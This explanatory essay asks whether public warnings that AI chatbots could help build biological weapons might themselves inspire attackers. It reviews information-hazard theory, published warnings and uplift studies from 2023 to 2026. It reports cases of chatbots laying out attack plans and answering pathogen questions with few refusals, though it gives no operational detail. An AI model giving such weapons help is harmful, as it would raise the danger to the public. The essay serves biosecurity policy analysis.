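# Whether public warnings about AI and biological weapons could encourage attackers

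## The worry and the terms it uses

Since 2023, legislators, journalists and companies that build artificial intelligence have warned that chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, could make biological weapons easier to build. These warnings might lead someone who wants to kill many people, but has never thought seriously about biology, to think that biological weapons are worth trying and that a chatbot is the tool to use. Specialists in biosecurity (the effort to prevent the misuse or escape of dangerous organisms) were arguing about whether warnings could have this kind of effect well before chatbots existed, and they still disagree.

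The scientists who give the warnings know that they could encourage attackers. Several described this problem in *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times report based on chatbot transcripts that experts had shared. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, had tested a chatbot for its maker before release, and it had laid out a plan for an attack. He asked the newspaper not to name the pathogen or print certain other details because he feared that they might inspire an attack. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared some of his transcripts but withheld others he thought too dangerous. Esvelt and other scientists worried that news coverage could give bad actors a road map, but they also hoped that public scrutiny would push the companies to make their products safer.

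The worry includes two fears. One is about directions, that a published transcript might tell a reader how to do something. The other is about inspiration, that a warning might encourage someone to attempt an attack. Leaving out the name of a pathogen does much less to prevent the second, because a reader who never learns which organism Relman discussed still learns that a chatbot's plan left a Stanford biosecurity expert badly shaken.

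Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, told The New York Times that companies cannot fix a problem if no expert warns them of it. But an expert can warn a company privately. Relman did so under contract, and the company added some protections, which he considered insufficient. The case for warning publicly therefore also depends on the belief that private warnings achieve too little, which may be true of some companies and not others.

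### Attackers, tools and uplift

Most of the argument is about would-be attackers, meaning people or groups that want to kill or injure many people but have not settled on a means. A warning might sway their choice because they are still making it.

Uplift is how much more able a person is to do harm with an AI system than without it. Somebody who could have found the same facts in a library has gained little. Researchers who measure uplift therefore have to decide what people without the AI system can use instead. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use large language models (the systems behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet. The tasks were all digital, so a novice who scored well might still be unable to make anything in a laboratory.

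Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that AI companies use to try to stop misuse. Developers apply them during training, at release and afterwards, so that one layer may catch what another misses, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth. Monitoring and bans only work if the company can see what its users do. It cannot see this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's files and run them independently. The weights are numbers in those files that set how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect, and they greatly affect what the model produces (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

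### How attention differs from instructions

Much of the vocabulary for this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable "some agent to cause harm". *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, adopted this definition almost word for word.

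Bostrom then sorted these hazards by the form the information takes. A blueprint for a weapon is a data hazard, because the danger lies in the details. An idea hazard can be dangerous without details. For example, just knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible could help a capable state decide to build one. For attention hazards, Bostrom claims that "the mere drawing of attention to some particularly potent or relevant ideas or data" adds to the risk, even when the ideas or data are already known.

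Bostrom argues that drawing attention to a danger can help an adversary even when the information is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a "vast search task" in working out which would serve best, and public discussion can shorten the search. If a society talks constantly about defending itself against viruses, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. Bostrom accepts the awkward consequence that the better defenders become at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

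A harmless example shows the difference between drawing attention to something and giving instructions. In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom considers the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller. The attempted ban made more people want to read it without adding any information to it. A warning about chatbots and biology could similarly interest a much smaller group of people who want to cause harm, without teaching them any laboratory techniques.

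*Spycatcher* also counts against the easy remedy of saying less. Bostrom brings it up to show that clumsy suppression backfires, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden thing is valuable. A newspaper that tells its readers it has left out the name of a pathogen runs a little of this risk. (It is probably still the right choice. Curiosity about an omission is a long way from possession of the thing omitted.)

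Bostrom catalogued ways in which information could do harm, but expressly declined to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. His paper therefore gives a reason to look for an attention effect, but no evidence that warnings about AI have had one. His definition also covers only true information, so a warning that overstates how easy biological weapons have become falls outside it, strictly speaking. A would-be attacker who believes the warning may still turn to biology. This matters because some critics of the warnings object mainly to exaggeration.

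People also use the term "attention hazard" loosely. One of the eleven unnamed specialists interviewed for *Anonymous answers*, a collection from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, worries "in particular about attention hazards" and compares biosecurity with the early 1940s, when the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. That comparison fits an idea hazard better. The idea that AI might help with biological weapons can no longer be kept secret, but people still disagree about whether repeating it does harm.

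### General and specific warnings

In a general warning, someone says that AI makes biological weapons easier to build but doesn't name a method, pathogen or weak system. A specific warning also names a system, pathogen, method or gap in defences. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes two general warnings from 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress that AI could soon be misused to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons" that could endanger millions.

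*Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, written for discussion groups by the biosecurity researchers Chris Bakerlee and Tessa Alexanian and last updated in May 2024, shows where practitioners draw the line between general warnings and hazardous detail. They are content for people to mention that some sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders poorly, but they think a list of those sellers would be an information hazard. The list would save a would-be attacker the trouble of finding a weakness that the general statement only says exists. In a close parallel from computer security, *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), a study of research ethics, considers researchers who find sensitive information that other people have accidentally left in a huge public archive of papers. Although the researchers did not expose the information, a secret is more accessible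 in practice in a published list of findings than among millions of files.

Bakerlee and Alexanian count the current ability of language models to provide information about classic biological weapons among the topics that seem safe to discuss, because people already know about it. They limit their worry about attention to information that is public but relatively obscure. Bostrom's definition has no such limit, and he calls it a mistake to suppose that an idea in the public domain can do no further harm. Both views could be roughly right if attention adds the most risk while an idea is still obscure and less as it becomes familiar. Whether general warnings about AI are harmless would then depend on how familiar would-be attackers, rather than biosecurity researchers, are with the message.

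Many published warnings are specific in some respects and general in others. The New York Times left out Relman's pathogen and did not identify his chatbot, but it named the products behind several other conversations. Zhang and colleagues leave out operational detail but name the models that their novices used, which makes their paper a specific warning, if a fairly mild one. In a statement about the paper's likely effects, they call their result a potential attention hazard because it shows that language models can help people with little training match experts on some tasks. They published it anyway, arguing that withholding it would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who have to design rules, training and access controls.

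This is much the same approach that Relman and Esvelt took when they described the danger but left out the instructions. It deals fairly well with the fear that a publication could guide an attacker, but does little to avoid attracting attackers' attention, since the danger is the part that gets noticed. Screening rules can miss the same problem. Atanda and colleagues single out a narrower class, the "information hazard of concern", for information that somebody could misapply with little or no modification to cause serious and widespread harm. A general warning would probably not qualify, because it contains nothing to apply, though they recognise elsewhere that publications can supply a motive as well as a blueprint.

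### Drawn to biology, or drawn to chatbots

The worry about warnings combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that warnings draw would-be attackers to biology when they might otherwise have chosen a gun, a bomb or no attack at all. The second is that warnings draw attackers to chatbots as a source of help. People often state the two claims together, and a warning that "AI makes biological weapons easier" does seem to advertise both biological weapons and chatbots.

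Warnings could draw attackers to biology but not to AI. A reader might come away persuaded that disease is a powerful weapon, but distrust chatbots (perhaps because the companies monitor them) and turn to textbooks or try to recruit a trained biologist. Warnings could plausibly have this effect even without AI. Leitenberg (2009) argued this in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, years before anyone could consult a chatbot, relying in part on a 1999 message in which an al-Qaeda leader traced the group's interest in biological weapons to its enemies' warnings.

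Warnings might draw attackers to chatbots without drawing them to biology. Someone who hears that chatbots give expert help with weapons might ask one about explosives. *Second Thoughts' To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* points out that AI's help with planning and operations also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, and concludes that AI does not yet much change the calculation for a person who wants to cause harm. If that is right, a warning might lead some people to use chatbots without making them more likely to choose biology over other methods. It also would not change the choice of weapon for an attacker who had already settled on biology and learns from the warning only about a new source of advice.

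The distinction affects both what counts as evidence and which remedies could work. A record of someone asking a chatbot about pathogens is relevant to the second claim, but it cannot show that a warning gave that person the idea of using biology. A company's safeguards might stop or expose an attacker who uses its chatbot, but not one who uses a library instead. Neither claim establishes that anyone becomes more dangerous, since a person who abandons a workable plan for a biological one that fails may do less harm.

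### Three positions on public warnings

The first position is Leitenberg's argument that terrorists can in effect learn from a steady stream of alarming predictions why biological weapons would be useful to them. The second is that warnings add nothing. One specialist told 80,000 Hours that mentioning a theoretical possibility gives no new idea to anyone with relevant knowledge, and that people without that knowledge would struggle to use it. The third is that warnings are needed because governments do not otherwise act. The same specialist argued that vulnerabilities which require political action and money "usually don't fix themselves", and that secrecy denies governments the chance to fix them.

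One person can evidently hold both the second and third positions, although they are in some tension, because a message that is news to legislators may also be news to other people. The specialist replies, in effect, that the attackers worth worrying about read the technical literature and legislators do not. This is plausible for a trained biologist with a grudge. It is less plausible for a would-be attacker who has not yet thought about biology. For that person, the argument has to rest on lack of skill, which help from a chatbot might change.

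People who think warnings advertise biological weapons to attackers also disagree about the remedy. Another specialist in the 80,000 Hours interviews believes that exotic stories about plagues built in a garage motivate dangerous people, and wants more open discussion of how slow, expensive and likely to fail such a project would be. The specialist who invoked the atomic bomb wants public disclosure only when there is no other way to reach the people who need to know. They disagree partly about who should be told and partly about what to say. Public statements about biological weapons may well push a would-be attacker in opposite directions, depending on whether they soberly describe the obstacles or present frightening possibilities.

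## What public warnings have said since 2023

Most of the prominent warnings describe the obstacles, though often long after the frightening part. The wording also tends to become more definite as a warning passes from a technical document to an interview and then to a headline, so it helps to start with what people first wrote.

### 2023: a classroom and a Senate hearing

An early warning came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which three groups of three or four students with no scientific background had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested candidate pathogens and answered questions about how people obtain them, mostly without refusing. Soice and colleagues concluded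 that once scientists credibly identify a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, language models will put it within reach of many people, including some with little laboratory experience.

An hour-long classroom exercise is weak evidence for this conclusion. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative exercise rather than a rigorous experiment, and they based the paper on what each group reported at the end. Every group had chatbots, so the results cannot show how far the students would have got with a search engine alone, and nobody attempted laboratory work. The paper also concedes that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert to reliably causing a pandemic.

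They published because they wanted countermeasures, including outside testing of new models and screening of all synthetic DNA. They judged the risk tolerable because none of the accessible pathogens was likely to cause a pandemic, even if somebody released it deliberately. That is a fair reason for thinking that the paper would make a poor set of directions. It is a weaker answer to the worry about inspiration, since a reader who takes the idea from the paper need not take the examples as well. It also makes the result less alarming, because the chatbots had mostly helped students find things that probably would not have worked. (Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the exercise, also helped prepare a demonstration for a White House meeting that year.)

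Dario Amodei was much more guarded about detail when he spoke to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether language models could contribute to misuse of biology. He said existing models could fill in some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that AI would supply all the missing pieces within two to three years unless developers added "appropriate guardrails and mitigations". He gave his findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any interested senator a private briefing. Anthropic had already briefed some government officials privately. At the public hearing, Amodei asked for laws, including compulsory safety tests for new models.

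Amodei seems to have left out the important condition about guardrails when he spoke. As quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, he goes straight from the missing pieces to "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Only five senators attended, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), but the message reached many more people. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported Amodei's warning that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons.

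### Checking the forecast

Amodei's forecast was about the systems of July 2025 to July 2026, so it can now be partly checked. He was roughly right about planning on paper. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts scored the participants who used Claude 4 models much higher and found substantially fewer critical failures in their plans.

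Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 review of the evidence, describes a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks. Some used mid-2025 models, and others used the internet without AI. Only 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the models did not help significantly. The trial does not settle whether Amodei's forecast was right, because it used models from the start of the period it covered, and later models are considerably more capable.

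In his later statements, Amodei also doesn't say that the forecast has come true. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that models were "likely now approaching the point" where, without safeguards, they could take someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process. In June 2026, a month before the forecast period ended, he signed a letter that called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed". By then there was good evidence that AI could supply many of the missing pieces on paper, but much less evidence that it could supply all of them in a laboratory. The absence of an attack doesn't count against his forecast, because it was about what AI could do without guardrails, and Anthropic and some of its rivals had added them.

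### 2025: companies warn about their own products

Until early 2025, AI developers generally said their models lacked dangerous abilities in biology. Stein-Perlman, who follows the companies' safety claims, pointed out that within a few months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying their most powerful models might have them.

Anthropic moved first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out measures to prevent theft of the model's weights and misuse for catastrophic harm. In a shorter statement, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed these protections, outlined its filters and monitoring, and presented the decision as a precaution. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, was less reserved in an interview excerpted by the Longterm Wiki. He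 gave examples of viruses that a person might try to make and said the company's modelling suggested "that this might be possible". The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the interview would have been more alarmed. By early 2026, according to Transformer, Anthropic was applying the same protections to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, because of its "demonstrated capabilities", so the uncertainty had shrunk.

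OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, told readers to expect models at the company's "High" level, though none existed yet. A model at this level could give beginners with some basic training enough help to produce a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI noted that access to laboratories and materials remained a barrier, and it withheld details that might help people get around its safeguards.

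The company's executives also briefed the press that day. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he worried more about people copying known threats than about new ones. Axios itself added that this mattered because society had to prepare for amateurs who "can more readily graduate from simple garage weapons to sophisticated agents". A would-be attacker could read that sentence as advice about what to try after a homemade bomb. Nothing in OpenAI's own post comes as close to encouraging attackers, which is what critics of the warnings fear.

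A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a public document about the product and its risks, OpenAI said that, as a precaution, it would treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

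Fortune's headline the next day, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025), left out the caution. OpenAI had declined to confirm that the product had this ability. The article itself was fairer, reporting the lack of definitive evidence and quoting OpenAI's phrase "precautionary approach". But many people see a headline without opening the article, and those people were told that a particular product could help someone make a biological weapon.

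Nolan also quoted Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, who was answering sceptics. Barak wrote that the idea that models only repeat what a search engine could find "may have been true in 2024" but no longer was, although he could not say for sure that this model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. He then explained that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear and radiological ones, so safety depends more on how few people have the knowledge and skill. This reasonably explains why a company that sells knowledge should be careful, but it also publicly compares weapons, which Bostrom thought could shorten an adversary's search.

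### Why developers publish risk levels

Companies make these announcements partly because their own safety policies require them to reach a decision about each new model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections if a model reaches a set capability threshold, or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets thresholds, and it commits the company to sharing what it learns so that society can make informed choices about new risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists disclosure as part of the revised policy, alongside evaluation and governance. Because both companies have to act before they have proof, their statements often combine a serious warning with an admission that the danger may not exist yet, which can easily be lost when others repeat the warning.

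Since 2025 some laws have also encouraged disclosure. Amodei describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency laws for large developers, with an exemption for companies that earn less than $500 million a year. The laws do not require companies to disclose the technical steps in making biological weapons that their safeguards block. Legislators therefore seem to have considered the risk of publishing instructions, and to have accepted whatever attention the disclosures attract.

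A large developer would now find it difficult to keep quiet about biology, but it would still have some choice about tone and audience. Kaplan's interview, the briefing for Axios and Barak's social media posts all went beyond a formal risk report, and the more quotable lines came from them.

### 2026: an essay, transcripts and an open letter

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about". He refused to explain how to make biological weapons, "for reasons that should be obvious". But he wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might already be helping substantially in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He did not give a starting likelihood, so the estimate is hard to interpret, because tripling a very small chance can still leave it very small.

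His main argument is that AI might give the ability to release a plague to people who have the motive but lack the skill. Few people who already have the ability want to use it, since they tend to be highly trained, with careers to lose. He thinks the best objection is that people with the motive may still not attack this way, because they may lack the patience for months of work or find disease unappealing as a weapon. He considers this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change "for any reason or no reason".

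Public warnings are one possible reason, but Amodei does not consider them when he discusses biology. He even writes that the wish to kill as many people as possible "unfortunately suggests bioweapons as the method". Policymakers need to understand that point, but it is also the conclusion critics would least want a would-be attacker to draw.

Unlike the earlier warnings, the New York Times report of April 2026 quoted chatbots' answers. The newspaper obtained more than a dozen conversations and showed them to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Some found parts of the answers realistic, and one thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Others doubted an amateur could follow such advice. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. Most experts told the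 newspaper that a major catastrophe remained unlikely, though dozens thought AI was among several advances that had meaningfully raised the risk.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports in a short AI-generated summary that major chatbots gave scientists detailed, step-by-step instructions. The summary leaves out the companies' objections and the experts' doubts.

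On 4 June 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI joined Amodei and dozens of others in an open letter asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA check their orders and customers (Foundation for American Innovation, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). They wrote that AI systems now do better than virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures, and that there is "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will meaningfully erode. Relman and Esvelt signed, and so did Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. The signatories wrote that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, so Kapoor could sign without changing his. Josh Wentzel, one of the organisers, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the letter was a chance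 to show lawmakers that AI companies and DNA sellers were equally concerned (*AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, 2026).

This is probably the most careful of the warnings, and it includes a concrete request. The signatories argue that sellers should keep records because "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse". This assumes that would-be attackers notice information about defences. If they do, they may also notice warnings that the barriers are coming down.

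Axios returned to the subject on 24 July with a much darker piece, *Behind the Curtain*. It reported that almost every AI leader Axios asked in private was most worried about a deadly pathogen that spreads too quickly and quietly to stop. The article includes the caveat "This isn't a likely scenario", followed a few lines later by "The experts aren't hedging".

The second remark introduces a survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The researchers put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 per cent, even with efforts to reduce the risk, and gave the same figure for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Without those efforts, they put both chances above 20 per cent. These estimates cover more than biological attacks. Help with biological or chemical weapons is only one part of the category, and $100 billion in damage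 would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Readers could easily miss this because the survey comes right after a paragraph about a killer pathogen.

The table compares these warnings. It excludes published comparisons of chatbots and accounts of people who asked chatbots about such weapons, such as a Wall Street Journal investigation and the cases Anthropic published in September 2026.

| Date and source | Main audience | Claim | Disclosed | Held back | Kind |
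|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, Soice and colleagues | Researchers and AI developers | Chatbots can help non-scientists identify and seek dangerous pathogens | Pathogens, chatbots and a gap in DNA screening | The full conversations | Specific |
| July 2023, Amodei (testimony) | Senators | Without guardrails, AI may supply all the missing steps in two to three years | The broad result of a six-month study | The steps involved; private briefings offered | General |
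| May 2025, Anthropic | Customers and other developers | Claude Opus 4 may need stricter protections | The model and the types of safeguard | Weapon-making detail | Specific |
| June 2025, OpenAI | Public, governments and researchers | Upcoming models should reach "High" in biology | The meaning of "High" and an outline of safeguards | Details that could help people evade safeguards | General |
| July 2025, OpenAI | Users and the public | ChatGPT Agent gets "High" safeguards as a precaution | The product and its risk level | Weapon-making detail | Specific |
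| January 2026, Amodei (essay) | Policymakers and general readers | Models may soon guide a non-biologist through the whole process | Models, an uplift estimate and a gap in DNA screening | How to make a weapon | Specific |
| April 2026, The New York Times | Newspaper readers | Chatbots have described how to make and use biological weapons | Several products and parts of their answers | Relman's pathogen and chatbot; Esvelt's most dangerous transcripts | Specific |
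| June 2026, open letter (Foundation for American Innovation) | Congress and state legislators | Knowledge barriers may erode, though present evidence is mixed | That the law does not require DNA screening | Pathogens, AI products and weak sellers | Specific, but only about a gap in the law |
| July 2026, Axios | General news readers | AI leaders privately fear an engineered pathogen most | Survey figures and a rough scenario | The leaders' individual answers, products and pathogens | General |

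Specific warnings became more common once companies started to apply special safeguards to particular products, because they then had to name the products. But specific warnings vary widely. The open letter is specific only because it points out a gap in the law, and it would be far less useful to an attacker than a chatbot transcript. General warnings, such as the Axios article, can also be more alarming than specific ones. When people held something back, it was nearly always practical detail and seldom the judgement that biology is the most dangerous use of AI.

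### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some critics think AI companies have self-interested reasons for warning about danger. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, reported in September 2026 that AI companies faced accusations of generating panic to show how powerful their models are. On this view, a product that could help make a weapon must be very good at biology, and a company that admits this looks both capable and responsible. Fortune (2026) argued that Anthropic's warnings had worked on engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, found it notable that OpenAI published its June 2025 post a day after accepting a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. The timing is weak evidence of motive, particularly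 since OpenAI also had a new class of models on the way.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the related accusation that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Market Briefs. He meant that Anthropic was frightening legislators into passing rules that would suit it and hurt smaller companies. Amodei replied that the company was committed to speaking honestly about both risks and benefits. The two state laws that Anthropic supported exempt smaller companies, which counts somewhat against Sacks's accusation, at least where start-ups are concerned.

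In its 2025 post on biological risk, Anthropic said "our aim is not alarmism" and described an AI-assisted biological attack as unlikely but very serious. Amodei wrote that filters blocking answers about biological weapons make up close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. That spending is decent evidence that Anthropic takes the risk seriously, though a company could sincerely fear misuse and still welcome the publicity.

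The warnings may also have harmed Anthropic. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) carried a Financial Times analysis which found that about five in every 1,000 words Anthropic and Amodei used publicly in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and some technologists blamed the company's repeated warnings. If they were right, the warnings were poor advertising, but that doesn't show that Anthropic expected the ban when it gave them. Most of the warnings that critics had in mind also concerned AI's dangers generally rather than biology.

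The accusation fits the academics less well, since Relman and the MIT students had no chatbot to sell. Other interests are possible. Esvelt is affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on DNA screening. Some of the DNA companies that signed the June letter already screen their orders, so a legal requirement would impose the same work on their competitors. These interests don't make the warnings false, and AI companies have test results on their own models that outsiders lack.

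A company's motive may matter more for how it words a warning. A company that wants to impress customers has reason to emphasise what its model can do, which would also interest a would-be attacker. It also has reason to emphasise its safeguards, and an attacker who believes those claims may avoid the product.

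## How a warning could change an attacker's choice

A warning adds to the danger only if it leads a would-be attacker to act differently. The person has to come across the warning and learn something new from it. They then have to conclude that a biological attack is feasible, switch from the weapon or source of help they would otherwise have used, and begin an attempt. The process can stop at any step, and people who disagree about warnings are often thinking of different steps.

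### From the warning to the attempt

Many would-be attackers will never see a particular warning, or will scroll past it. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who study protective security at Coventry University, discuss research on persuasion in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026). Media messages usually have fairly limited effects, because people are stubborn and inattentive and interpret messages through their existing beliefs and the people around them. The three were writing about AI-made terrorist propaganda, and the comparison with warnings isn't exact. A recruiter has to persuade somebody to become violent, whereas a would-be attacker who reads a warning already wants to kill, so the warning only has to affect the choice of means, which is probably easier.

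The person also has to learn something new from the warning. Anyone who lived through the Covid-19 pandemic already knows that disease can kill on a huge scale. In *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, the security consultant Sara Harmouch (2025) quotes al-Qaeda's commentary on the pandemic, which described major economies in ruins and armies "pinned down by an invisible enemy". Someone who drew that lesson may still learn from a warning that chatbots could help with an attack, or that the people who build them are worried about this.

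Wording probably matters most when the reader judges whether a biological attack is feasible. The virus expert's comparison with rebuilding a Swiss watch may discourage a person who reads it, but someone who sees only the headline may stay interested. Glazzard and colleagues use the term "affordance" for what a tool enables a particular user to do, and "false affordance" for a use that the tool only appears to offer. An attacker has to choose based on what a tool appears to offer, and an attempt based on an exaggerated warning is more likely to fail.

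Someone who thinks a biological attack is feasible may still prefer a gun or another weapon they already know how to get and use. Warnings rarely compare biological weapons with these alternatives, though the Axios sentence about graduating from "simple garage weapons" unfortunately did. An attacker faces a similar choice about whether to switch to a chatbot, and may decide against it for fear of being monitored.

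The last step is to begin an attempt, which here means doing something practical, such as recruiting a specialist or looking for equipment. Asking a chatbot a question out of curiosity doesn't count. Many people who like the idea of an attack will never get this far, because it takes money, privacy and months of patience, and anyone they involve might go to the police.

The steps can also come in a different order. A warning might make someone curious enough to question a chatbot before they have any opinion about whether an attack is feasible, and a confident answer might then persuade them that it is. A refusal could prevent this, which gives the company a chance to interrupt the effect of its own warning, unless the person is using an open-weight model.

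### A formula for added attempts

A short formula makes it easier to see how much depends on each step:

added attempts = N × e × u × c

N is the number of would-be attackers, and e is the share of them who learn something new from the warning. People who never see the warning count as learning nothing. Of the people who learn something, u is the share who then think a biological attack is feasible. Of those, c is the share who switch to biology and begin an attempt, excluding anyone who would have attempted a biological attack anyway.

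Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, and that e is 0.1, u is 0.2 and c is 0.05. All four figures are invented, and nobody should read them as estimates. The warning tells 100 people something new, 20 of them come to think biology feasible, and one begins an attempt:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1

If any one factor is ten times smaller, the result falls to 0.1 added attempts per warning, or one for every ten warnings of this kind. The table shows where people drop out in each case.

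| Invented case | Would-be attackers | Learn something new | Think biology feasible | Added attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| N falls to 100 | 100 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| e falls to 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| u falls to 0.02 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.1 |
| c falls to 0.005 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.1 |

If two factors are each ten times too high, the corrected answer is 0.01. Nobody knows any of the four to within a factor of ten, so a person can reach almost any conclusion with figures that each look reasonable. The formula is more useful for showing which factor people disagree about. For example, the specialist who told 80,000 Hours that general statements teach competent people nothing was arguing that e is close to zero for them. Amodei's worry that motives can change "for any reason or no reason" is about c.

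A warning that led to one extra bioterrorism attempt in a year would roughly double the usual number. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year, and many of the events in such counts were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. Even a doubling would be very hard to detect, because if incidents happen independently at an average rate of one a year, about a quarter of all years will have two or more by chance. Attempts that fail quietly may also never be recorded. The lack of any visible jump since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that warnings are harmless. A single bad year would also be weak evidence that they cause harm.

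The four factors also depend on one another. The people most likely to act, those already fascinated by mass killing, are also the most likely to have heard about biological weapons before. If most of the 100 people who learn something new are only casually interested, c will be low among them. A researcher who measured e by surveying newspaper readers and took c from the histories of committed terrorists would be multiplying figures for two different groups, and would probably get too high an answer.

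The formula leaves out people whom a warning deters. Someone leaning towards biology might read that companies report suspicious users, or that trained scientists struggle with the work, and choose another method or give up. Subtracting these people would give the net effect, which could be negative, particularly for warnings that discuss obstacles and safeguards at length.

A warning might also bring forward an attempt that would have come later. Bakerlee and Alexanian give a hypothetical example about publishing a weapon design. If the design would become widely known in ten years anyway, the world would be exposed to it for twenty of the next thirty years. Publishing it today would expose the world for all thirty, which raises the risk from it by half. This argument applies only partly to warnings that just draw attention to the idea. The message that AI might help with biological weapons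 has been public since 2023, so a new warning can bring its discovery forward only for people who have not yet noticed it.

### Why the speaker matters

A chief executive who warns about his own product may persuade more people than a critic who says the same thing. Listeners tend to believe statements that could hurt the speaker, and a company that calls its product dangerous invites regulation and lawsuits. A critic lacks the company's test results and has an obvious reason to make the model sound as bad as possible. The executive's warning should therefore have a higher u in the formula, and probably a higher e too, because more news outlets will carry it.

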